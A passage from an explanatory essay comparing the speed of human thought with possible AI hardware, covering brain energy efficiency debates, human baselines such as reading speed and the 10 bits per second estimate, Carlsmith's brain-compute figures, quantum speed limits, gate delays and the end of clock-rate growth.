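Erdil favours throughput partly because people often claim that fast AI would speed up history. If all AI systems together did far more arithmetic than humanity's 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, Erdil would accept that their thinking had become faster in an important sense. A commenter replied that the pace of history depends more on serial speed, because a researcher working 10 to 100 times faster could fit decades of work into a year. Adding researchers can't always achieve this, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Others pointed out that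 experiments and manufacturing would still slow down a fast researcher.

Erdil rejects the inference from clock rates to a factor of 10 million, but doesn't deny that AI systems can think faster than people. Throughput also matters because it sets the minimum hardware a fast mind needs. If a brain's thinking takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, doing the same operations a million times faster takes 10²¹ a second, so a single mind at that speed would need the full output of about a million H100s.

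## The view that the brain is slow because speed costs energy

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and GPU software, accepts that chips are about a million times faster than neurons in both clock rate and signal speed. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain evolved slow parts because faster ones would use more energy. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts (the usual estimate is 20) and argues that a large, slow brain gets more intelligence from that power than a small, fast one would.

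### From 10 watts to 10 megawatts

Cannell first argues that low voltage alone doesn't explain the brain's slowness. A common approximation makes a transistor's maximum switching rate proportional to (V − T)² ÷ V, where V is its supply voltage and T is the threshold voltage at which it turns on. For a modern chip, Cannell takes V as 1 volt and T as about 0.5 volts. For a neuron, Cannell uses 0.070 and 0.055 volts, the sizes of its resting voltage and firing threshold. By this rule, a chip at the neuron's voltages would switch at about 13 MHz instead of 1 GHz, which is about 80 times slower but still thousands of times faster than any neuron fires.

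The comparison is loose, because a neuron isn't made of transistors. It fires when charged atoms cross its membrane through protein channels, which takes about a millisecond however much energy is available. A neuron that fires a million times a second may never have been able to evolve. Cannell's explanation works better for firing rates that neurons can reach. An ordinary neuron can fire dozens of times a second, but the median rate in awake patients was 2 spikes a second, and saving energy is a plausible reason for the difference.

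Cannell's next step is that power rises in proportion to the switching rate. Each spike uses some energy, so a million times as many spikes per second need a million times the power. Cannell imagines an artificial brain on neuromorphic hardware, which copies the brain's layout by having each electronic synapse both store a weight and multiply by it. If this machine were as efficient as a brain, its power would rise as follows:

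| Top rate | Speed-up factor | Power | Energy per second's worth of human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 | 10 watts | 10 joules |
| 1 MHz | 1,000 | 10 kilowatts | 10 joules |
| 1 GHz | 1,000,000 | 10 megawatts | 10 joules |

The last column follows from Cannell's figures. A faster machine draws more power but finishes sooner, so each thought takes the same energy. The heat is harder to deal with, because a brain-sized machine drawing 10 megawatts would become hotter than the surface of the sun without active cooling.

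Ten megawatts may be too low an estimate for a machine that is only as efficient as the brain. By Cannell's own rule, the brain's voltages support only megahertz rates, so a gigahertz machine would need a higher voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire or a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, so each operation would use more energy.

A machine more efficient than the brain would need less power, but Cannell sees little room for improvement. He argues that a synapse performs the equivalent of a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision, which takes thousands of charged particles, and that the brain as a whole is within a factor of ten or so of the physical limit for its size. Yudkowsky's figures imply only 4 watts, 2.5 million times less than Cannell's 10 megawatts, because they assume that each synaptic operation erases only one bit.

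*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes Cannell's premise. A contest announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) drew more than a hundred technical comments. The organizer, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, writes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that Cannell's model of the energy lost in wires is probably invalid, but many of the points about design trade-offs are still sensible.

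A million-fold speed-up would take 10 megawatts at the brain's own energy efficiency. If Cannell is wrong and a machine could do the brain's work on a thousandth of the energy, the same speed-up would take 10 kilowatts.

### A large memory or a fast one

Cannell also argues that a brain with a fixed power budget has to trade memory against speed. Each use of a weight takes energy, so the budget limits the number of weights multiplied by the number of times per second the network uses each one.

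In a later essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 100 trillion synaptic operations a second. It has 100 trillion synapses, so each performs about one operation a second. A machine that performed the same total number of operations a second, but ran each synapse a million times faster, could have only 100 million synapses, compared with about 50 million in a fruit fly.

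Cannell thinks the large, slow design is better for learning, because a learner has to store what it has experienced. Over a lifetime, a person takes in perhaps 10 billion glimpses, each of which could be compressed to about 100,000 bits, for a total of 10¹⁵ bits. The brain can store about the same amount if it has 200 trillion synapses that hold 5 bits each. Cannell doubts that this is a coincidence, but the match is weak evidence, because either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten and people forget most of what they see.

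The argument doesn't depend on the match, though. A small, fast network would run out of room, overwrite what it had learned, and then have to use its extra speed to relearn it.

One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that speed can sometimes replace memory. A program that must find the sine of an angle in two clock cycles has to look it up in a giant table, while a program with 200 cycles can calculate it with almost no memory. The brain has time for few sequential steps, so it may have to store answers that a faster machine could calculate when needed.

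Cannell replied that fetching data from a distant memory uses energy, so methods that keep data close to the circuits and do many things at once usually use less energy, even if they take up more memory. Neither side could say how much of human thinking works like the table of sines.

### Why more GPUs don't make one mind faster

GPUs are an example of hardware that keeps memory and arithmetic apart. Cannell estimates that one GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand GPUs could hold the network and do enough arithmetic for a thousand copies of it. Together they would draw about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy, which is 100 times the power Cannell allows for a brain.

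It might seem that the same GPUs could run one copy a thousand times faster instead. Cannell says they couldn't, and that adding more GPUs would mainly produce more copies. Erdil's simple formula for communication between GPUs supports this. Suppose a brain-sized network has 100 layers and takes up 100 trillion bytes, and each GPU reads a trillion bytes a second. The formula then gives these speeds for a single copy:

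| GPUs | Forward passes per second |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

About 4,000 GPUs works best. The limit again comes from the microsecond each message takes, so hardware with faster links would do better.

Moving the weights also takes a lot of energy. In a large GPU, each weight has to travel about 3 centimetres from memory to the arithmetic circuits. Cannell calculates that moving 10¹⁵ bits that far takes about 3,000 joules, so a network that did this 100 times a second would need 300 kilowatts. Many copies of the network can share that energy, because a weight that has reached the circuits can serve all of them. A single fast mind has no copies to share it with, so at a million times the pace it would need 300 gigawatts, more than half the average electricity consumption of the United States.

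In a brain, the weights stay in the synapses and only the neurons' outputs have to travel. A brain has roughly 10,000 times as many weights as outputs, which explains most of the gap between 300 gigawatts and 10 megawatts. This is why Cannell expects very fast minds to run on neuromorphic hardware. Cannell thought a thousand-fold speed-up of a brain-sized model would not be possible on GPUs in the near future, but probably would be on advanced neuromorphic chips.

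### What Cannell's conclusion rules out

Cannell concludes that a superintelligence built from conventional circuits (not quantum or reversible ones) could think only slightly faster than an artificial brain with equivalent hardware and the same clock rate.

An artificial brain with a clock rate of 1 GHz could be a million times faster than a biological one without contradicting Cannell's conclusion, which compares two machines. One critic complained that the words "at the same clock rate" remove any difference in hardware speed from the start.

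Cannell answered that digital minds can think much faster than people, but only if their design resembles the brain's. Like Bostrom, Cannell estimates that the brain completes quick tasks such as recognizing an object in at most about a hundred sequential steps, and believes this is close to the minimum. If so, a better program couldn't do these tasks in far fewer steps, and any large gain in speed would have to come from faster hardware.

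The energy argument therefore gives a limit on speed per watt. It explains why an animal that must find its own food would have a slow brain. A machine, however, can draw on a power station. Vaniver, a commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, compared this to birds and planes. A bird may fly further per calorie, but a plane crosses the Atlantic much faster, and airlines can buy plenty of fuel.

On Cannell's figures, the electricity for a fast mind would be cheap. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 megawatts cost $500 an hour. In that hour, a machine that thought a million times faster than a human would do 114 years' worth of human thinking, at less than $5 per year of thinking. A 10-watt machine that thought at human speed would use the same amount of electricity to do that thinking over 114 years. The owner of the fast machine would still have to pay for the hardware, the power connection and the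 cooling.

Cannell agrees that digital minds can run faster by using more energy, and says that GPT-4, for example, ran roughly 10,000 times faster than a brain during training. But training processes many pieces of text in parallel, so most of that speedup comes from higher throughput rather than lower latency.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell also argues against a sudden leap in AI abilities, on the grounds that if brains are already efficient, an AI has little room to improve itself quickly.

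### Power density as a sign of room for speed

Max H, one of the critics of Erdil's essay on clock rates, also starts from energy but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Max H compares power density, the power that each cubic centimetre uses:

- A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre.
- A brain gives off about 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre.

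These figures differ by a factor of 100,000, although Max H later put the gap at roughly 10,000. Below about 5 GHz, engineers can trade power for clock rate fairly directly. Max H therefore argues that the brain's computations, if someone worked out how to run them on silicon, could run thousands of times faster by using more power in the same space. On this view, the brain is slow because biology couldn't build anything that used power so intensively.

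The factor of 10,000 happens to match the speed-up in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Max H takes this as support for comparing clock rates. But the power figure is based only on the silicon. A processor also needs a heat sink and fans or pumps, which take up far more space than the chip, and including them would greatly shrink the gap.

Even if the gap is 10,000, that much extra power allows a 10,000-fold speed-up only if the chip uses no more energy per thought than the brain. Cannell's estimate of 1 kilowatt per copy implies that GPUs use 100 times more. At that efficiency, a brain-sized machine drawing 10,000 times the brain's power, or 100 kilowatts, could think 100 times faster than a person. A larger machine could draw more power at the same density, but its signals would have to travel further.

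## What counts as the speed of human thought

These views disagree partly because they use different measures of speed. The A100 chip in Erdil's essay is 1.4 million times faster than the brain when its clock rate is compared with the rate at which neurons spike, about ten times faster by reading speed, and 20 to 200 times slower by Erdil's count of total arithmetic. All three comparisons can be right because each uses a different human baseline.

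### Neural events and reaction times

People who argue that a million-fold speed-up is possible usually start from the firing rate of the fastest neurons, which is 1,000 spikes a second, or one every millisecond. Signals between brain regions take longer than that. At 3 to 6 metres per second, a signal takes 17 to 33 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while their main electrical rhythms kept much the same frequencies. Jiang cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that muscles constrain these frequencies. Muscle proteins differ little between mammals, so the brain's commands have to arrive within similar windows of time. If so, the brain's timing has a cause besides energy use, and that cause wouldn't apply to a machine without muscles.

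These measures suit a faithful copy of a brain, but a language model has no spikes to compare.

Reaction time is the time between an event and a person's response to it. In the simplest test, a person presses a key as soon as a light appears. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) says that Francis Galton's 19th-century tests of this kind found times under 190 milliseconds in young people. Modern times are longer, with studies cited in *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* finding 231 to 397 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues attribute part of the increase to delays in the computers that run the tests. A fair rough estimate is 200 to 300 milliseconds.

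Much of a simple reaction time is spent on seeing and moving. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, volunteers pressed a key about 265 milliseconds after an arrow appeared. Electrodes at the back of the head detected the brain's visual response after 105 to 114 milliseconds, which leaves about 155 for the decision and the movement together. *Electrophysiological Correlates of Changes in Reaction Time Based on Stimulus Intensity* notes that the total also depends on the length of the axons and the number of synapses along the way. Simple reaction time is therefore a better measure of the body's nerve pathways than of how fast someone can reason.

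### Reading and speech

Human reading speed can be compared more directly with the speed of today's AI systems. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making language models respond faster, cites a reading speed of 4 to 7 tokens a second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 180 to 315 words a minute.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a higher figure. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in 7 to 9 letters, or 28 to 45 characters a second. At five letters a word, that is 7 to 12 tokens a second. But Zheng and Meister also say speed readers triple their rate to reach 700 words a minute, which implies an ordinary rate of about 230 words a minute, or 5 tokens a second. The range of 4 to 7 tokens a second is therefore reasonable.

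The usual figure for speech, 160 words a minute or 3.6 tokens a second, is a recommended pace for narrating lessons. Coupé and colleagues measured real speech in 17 languages and found that it carries about 39 bits a second. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.) Their figure measures the information in the sounds of speech, many of which a listener could guess from earlier words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) also cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 bits a second at the level of words.

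Reading speed measures how fast people follow thoughts that someone else has worked out. Producing text is slower. An average typist types 51 words a minute, or 1.1 tokens a second, and composing something difficult can be far slower.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister compare many kinds of human activity in bits per second. They estimate that people take in, choose and act on information at about 10 bits a second, while the light-sensing cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion.

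Their method counts only the differences that matter to a task. Hitting a different key changes a typist's text, but hitting the same key harder doesn't. In the language of information theory, the information in an action is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. This remaining uncertainty is noise, and it is zero for a perfect performance. When it is zero, a choice among N equally likely actions carries log₂ N bits of information.

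An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, rather than the 5 or 6 bits that a keyboard with dozens of keys would suggest, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests they rely on this predictability. Meister explained the figure more simply to The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second. A choice among 1,024 options is 10 bits.

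To check whether fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister turned to contests that separate looking from moving. A blindfolded speedcuber studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. In one record solve, the inspection took 5.5 seconds and the solving about 7. The other calculations work in much the same way:

| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 bits ÷ 300 seconds | 4.9 |
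| Copying English on a keyboard | 10 characters a second × 1 bit | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits ÷ 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Recognizing two drawings out of 1,000 possible objects | 20 bits ÷ 0.5 seconds | 40 |

Their full list runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. They consider the individual estimates reliable to within a factor of two, but at least one looks less reliable than that. They put top Tetris players at 7 bits a second, but the numbers they give (36 possible placements and three to four pieces a second) imply 16 to 21.

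Other experiments give similar or lower rates. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) found that people can select what to process at no more than 3 to 4 bits a second. People pointing with a mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

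Critics object mainly to what the figure omits. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, though, he found the argument "pretty airtight". In 2025, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a formal reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

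Paradromics, a company that sells brain interfaces and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimated that describing human posture takes about 465 bits a second. It counted fourteen groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and checked ten times a second. This calculation treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the one before. Real movement is smoother, so the true figure for the same joints would be lower.

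Another objection is that the rate may not be fixed. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that earlier claims of a constant rate came from simple tests of choosing between a few options. When people followed a moving target, the rate rose with the task's difficulty.

Jiang accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but interprets it as the rate of high-level choices. A skilled Rubik's Cube solver decides which face to turn only a few times a second, while fingers, reflexes and touch handle the details of each turn. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings underlies those choices.

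A worse problem with using this measure to compare minds with machines is that it counts results and leaves out the work behind them. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then answers yes or no has produced one bit. A typical American home internet connection downloads 262 million bits a second, 26 million times the human rate, without doing any thinking.

### The brain's total arithmetic

Erdil's preferred measure avoids that problem by counting computations. The usual figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the most thorough examination of it is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 percent chance that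 it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The main estimate multiplies three numbers, which Carlsmith sets out in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020):

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second.
3. Modelling the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

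The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, and other methods give even wider ranges. One method starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scales up to the whole brain. If the retina only detects edges and motion, this method puts the brain at 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output use far more arithmetic, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these higher estimates less weight, partly because the networks may use many more operations than the retina's task requires.

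AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* skips the third step, which is the hardest to estimate, and counts only signals crossing synapses. Using slightly different inputs, it puts the rate at 18 trillion to 640 trillion signals a second. This is a measure of how much communication a simulated brain would need, but not how much computing.

Carlsmith warns that the phrase "FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has no clear meaning, just as it is unclear how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Carlsmith instead estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, which is like asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. The estimates assume that the machine has all the memory and memory bandwidth it needs.

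### Time to finish a task

Comparing how long a person and a machine take to do the same task comes closest to the definition of the speed-up factor. This comparison requires no theory of spikes, bits or operations, but it does not separate speed from skill.

Typing speed depends heavily on skill. The New York Times reports that a small fraction of the 168,000 volunteers in the typing study typed 120 or more words a minute, compared with an average of 51. The fast typists are faster because they have practised and waste less effort, not because their neurons work at more than twice the speed. Method matters for machines too, as Erdil's example of the 1997 chess programs shows.

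Isolating the effect of hardware on speed requires running the same method on different machines. A whole brain emulation would allow this, since it could run unchanged on faster computers. A language model's speed relative to a person's depends on the task and on whether the person is a beginner or an expert.

### What a million-fold speed-up demands

Multiplying each human baseline by a million gives a set of targets for hardware:

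| Measure | Human baseline | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest firing | 1,000 spikes a second | 1 billion a second |
| Signal crossing 10 cm of cortex | 17–33 milliseconds | 17–33 nanoseconds |
| Simple reaction | 200–300 milliseconds | 200–300 nanoseconds |
| Reading | 4–7 tokens a second | 4–7 million tokens a second (140–250 nanoseconds each) |
| Information in conscious tasks | 10 bits a second | 10 million bits a second |
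| Total arithmetic | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (10¹³–10¹⁷) | 10²¹ FLOP/s (10¹⁹–10²³) |
| A task that takes an hour | 1 hour | 3.6 milliseconds |

Reaction time and reading lead to nearly the same target, a finished result roughly every 200 nanoseconds. A fast mind would also have to meet the arithmetic target, which is much less certain. Across Carlsmith's range, the earlier figure of a million H100s could be anywhere from 10,000 to 100 million.

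### Why a token is only a rough unit of thought

The reading target is the easiest to test on a language model, since developers already report speeds in tokens per second. But people don't think in tokens, and often don't think in words, so counting words would miss some of their thinking. For example, Zheng and Meister describe how memory champions learn long strings of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the route.

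Models don't use a fixed number of tokens per thought either. Many now write long reasoning before they answer, which people don't usually read. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this reasoning accounted for 94.7 percent of the cost of a typical run. If reasoning and answer tokens cost the same and the prompt costs little, the model writes about 18 tokens of reasoning for each token of the answer. To deliver answers at reading speed, it would have to generate text almost 20 times faster than a person reads.

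Some of that reasoning is padding. When an experiment in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) discouraged a small model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm", its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially as the problems got harder.

Researchers have also checked whether models spend more tokens on the problems that take people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that they do on puzzles that ask for the best explanation, even after correcting for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people and models find the same problems hard, not how many tokens equal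 a second of human thought.

The speed a model needs depends on how many tokens it takes to solve a problem. Suppose a problem takes a person ten minutes. To be a million times faster, a model has to solve it in 600 microseconds. If it needs 10,000 tokens, it has to write about 17 million tokens a second, or one every 60 nanoseconds. If it needs 1,000 tokens, it has 600 nanoseconds for each.

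## How fast one operation and one signal can be

A very fast neuron can fire two spikes a millisecond apart. At a million times human speed, that interval would be a nanosecond. To keep that pace, the hardware's parts must change state and send their results to the next parts quickly enough. Physics limits the speed of both steps, but present devices reach engineering limits long before physical ones.

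### The shortest possible step

To carry out a step, a computer has to change something physical, such as a voltage or the direction of a magnet. A measurement must always be able to tell the new state from the old one. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) counts a move from one state to an orthogonal one as the elementary step of a computation.

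Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved how short that step can be. If a system's average energy is E, measured from the lowest energy it can have, then the time t it needs to reach an orthogonal state obeys

t ≥ πħ ÷ 2E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Doubling the energy halves the minimum time.

This limit exists because a quantum state combines components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The system reaches an orthogonal state once the components have drifted far enough out of step, and higher energies make them drift faster. The fastest possible system has two equal components, one at the lowest energy and one at 2E. It meets the limit exactly, but then returns to its starting state. A system that passes through a long series of different states,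 as a computer does, needs at least twice as long to reach each one.

An older limit, from Mandelstam and Tamm in 1945, uses the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. Deffner and Campbell (2017) explain in *Quantum speed limits* that the spread can be huge even when the average is small. The older limit alone would therefore let a system with little energy change almost instantly, which the newer theorem rules out.

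One electronvolt, roughly the energy of a chemical bond, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. With that much energy, the shortest possible step takes 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, about one femtosecond. A neuron operates on a scale of milliseconds, about a trillion times slower.

A step of one nanosecond needs only a millionth of an electronvolt. The random motion of atoms at room temperature involves about 25,000 times as much energy, so a practical circuit has to use far more than the theorem's minimum for its signals to stand out from the noise. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a million-fold speed-up. Its minimum applies to the energy a system contains, which a machine could in principle reuse, and doesn't determine how much energy has to turn into heat.

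A device can run close to this limit and still be slow. In *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, Ishida and Hasegawa (2025) ran the same operation up to 500,000 times in a row on an IBM quantum processor. From the total running time, they calculated that flipping one quantum bit took 32 nanoseconds. A flip that fast needs at least 5.2 × 10⁻²⁷ joules, and the energies typical of such circuits are at most about six times higher. The processor is therefore nearly as fast as its energy allows, but that energy is so small that one flip takes 32 cycles of a 1 GHz clock.

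### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies the theorem to an imaginary computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass were available as energy for computing, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²), enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A mind a million times faster than a human's needs roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of those took 100,000 elementary steps, the imaginary computer would be more than 10²⁰ times faster than necessary.

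This figure is a theoretical limit, and Lloyd warns that no one may ever reach it. The computer would have to hold 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the energy of a 21-megaton bomb, in one litre while controlling every step. Lloyd points out that in real computers, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the particles, and only a tiny fraction is used for logic. They also use billions of electrons to store one bit, which makes them reliable and easier to manufacture.

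The figure also measures throughput. Dividing the energy among more gates slows each gate but leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged. A designer who wants one fast chain of steps has to concentrate the energy in a few gates.

### Why energy alone doesn't cap computing speed

The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. It limits computing speed only if every operation has to produce an orthogonal state. Margolus and Levitin read their result as a maximum number of gate operations per second, according to *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026), and many later writers followed them. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that this reading is wrong.

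Jordan describes a quantum system that carries out G operations, with a counter that records how far it has got:

1. The counter doesn't start at a single value. It starts as a wave spread over about G values.
2. Jordan adds about G steps that do nothing at each end of the computation. The wave begins entirely inside the first set, so no real work has been done at the start.
3. The wave moves along the counter, and the operations happen as it passes. It ends up inside the last set, where the result is complete.

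The wave is so wide that it overlaps almost completely with itself a moment earlier. The whole run therefore passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many operations it contains. At a given energy, all G operations together take roughly the theorem's minimum time for flipping a single bit.

The ratio of speed to energy grows without limit in Jordan's system, but the speed itself does so only if the forces between the parts grow too. Jordan leaves open whether such a system could withstand noise.

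Distance still limits how fast an operation can be. If parts can't be packed beyond some density and signals can't exceed some speed, an operation on two neighbouring parts takes at least as long as a signal between them. If the parts are one nanometre apart, about as close as atoms allow, light takes 3.3 attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second) to travel from one to the next. A cube of 10¹⁵ such parts would be a tenth of a millimetre wide, and light would take a third of a picosecond to cross it.

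Limits like these matter little to engineers because they lie so far beyond what machines achieve. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, calls such limits loose, and calls those close to what machines achieve tight. According to estimates from basic physics, including Lloyd's, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue for another 150 to 600 years, while the industry's estimate at the time was 10 to 20 years.

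Other limits look firm until someone finds a way around them. The usual rule for how sharply light can focus implies that lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can't print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers printed much smaller features by distorting the pattern in advance so that the blurred image came out right. Markov advises examining the assumptions behind a limit before treating it as final.

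### From gate delays to clock ticks

Engineers use a standard gate delay to compare the speed of circuits made with different manufacturing processes. It is the time an inverter (a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) takes to drive four copies of itself. *COMPOSE* (Juneja, Harish and Ranjan, 2026) gives a delay of 10.9 picoseconds for a 40-nanometre process and 3.24 picoseconds for a newer 12-nanometre one.

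| Event | Time | Number that fit into a millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between spikes in the fastest neurons | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Flip of a quantum bit on IBM's processor | 32 nanoseconds | 31,000 |
| Tick of a 1 GHz clock | 1 nanosecond | 1 million |
| Gate delay, 40-nanometre process | 10.9 picoseconds | 92 million |
| Gate delay, 12-nanometre process | 3.24 picoseconds | 309 million |
| Shortest possible step at 1 electronvolt | 1.03 femtoseconds | 970 billion |

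A gate delay of 3.24 picoseconds is about 3,000 times longer than the shortest possible step at one electronvolt. Real gates use much more energy than one electronvolt. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules for each operation, which is enough in theory for a step of 1.7 attoseconds. The gate delay is about two million times longer than that step.

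Reilly and Lloyd attribute the gap to each gate moving millions of electrons. Their figure for the transistor's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, implies only about 600 electrons at one volt, although a gate also has to charge the wires attached to it. With either number, a gate has to move many electrons through a resistance, which takes far longer than changing a single quantum state.

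The chip that Juneja and colleagues studied runs at 1 GHz, so each clock tick lasts 309 gate delays. In that time, a signal must pass through the circuit that selects the inputs, the arithmetic unit, a local switch and one or more routers, and then settle in a storage element. Some operations finish early. Comparing two bits takes little more than one layer of gates. Addition takes longer because it has to carry digits from one column to the next, and multiplication is usually the slowest arithmetic operation. Reading from memory takes even longer and needs two ticks.

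Each clock tick must be long enough for the slowest one-tick path, so quick operations leave much of the tick unused. Juneja and colleagues wrote software that finds consecutive quick operations and runs them within a single tick. On average, this halved the time from input to output without a faster clock.

Hardware with a million-fold speed-up must therefore produce a useful result within a nanosecond, or about 300 gate delays, for each millisecond of the brain's activity. Switching a transistor once in that time would be easy. The design with one multiplier for every connection needed a 10 GHz clock, so it would have only 31 gate delays per tick.

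### Why clock rates stalled

Heat held clock rates back even though transistors kept getting faster. The power a switching circuit uses is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is how often it switches. Until the early 2000s, engineers kept this under control by shrinking the voltage along with everything else, a recipe called Dennard scaling.

Suppose every length and the voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance falls by the same factor, the square of the voltage halves, and the transistors can switch 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the heat from each square centimetre stays the same. If the voltage doesn't fall, each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit into the same area, so the heat from each square centimetre doubles.

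The voltage stopped falling because a transistor switches quickly and reliably only when its supply is well above its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. Lowering the threshold as well makes the transistor leak current when it should be off. The insulating layer that controls the transistor was also already only a few atoms thick, so it could not get much thinner.

According to Markov, supply voltages had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts by 2014. They have hardly changed since. *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors* (2026) uses 0.6 volts for a coming generation of chips, a figure from the industry's 2023 roadmap. Simple circuits can work at about 0.2 volts. Running circuits close to the threshold voltage can cut energy use by up to a factor of 100, but makes them slower.

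*Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) dates the turning point to 2003, when Intel's Prescott processor reached 115 to 130 watts, the most that ordinary cooling could handle. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor the next year. Forecasters had expected 10 GHz from the 45-nanometre generation, but its processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. From 2005, manufacturers put several cores on each chip instead of raising clock speeds.

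Gargini puts the maximum clock speed at 5 to 6 GHz, while Perkowitz gives 3 to 5 GHz. The laws of physics allow faster clocks. For example, a clock cycle of 20 gate delays in the 12-nanometre process would last 65 picoseconds, which corresponds to 15 GHz, but the chip would need much stronger cooling.

### How large a fast machine can be

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The fastest axons carry signals at 100 metres per second. A million times that is 100 million metres per second, a third of the speed of light, so a brain-sized machine could send signals across itself a million times faster than the fastest axons could. Signals in copper wiring travel at 150 million metres per second, so a machine wired with copper could be one and a half times as wide as the brain and still achieve that speedup. A machine whose signals travelled at the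 speed of light could be three times as wide.

Most of the brain is much slower, which leaves more room. Signals between distant regions of the cortex take 17 to 33 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres. To keep the same delays relative to its own pace, a machine must satisfy

width ≤ signal speed × the brain's delay ÷ speed-up factor

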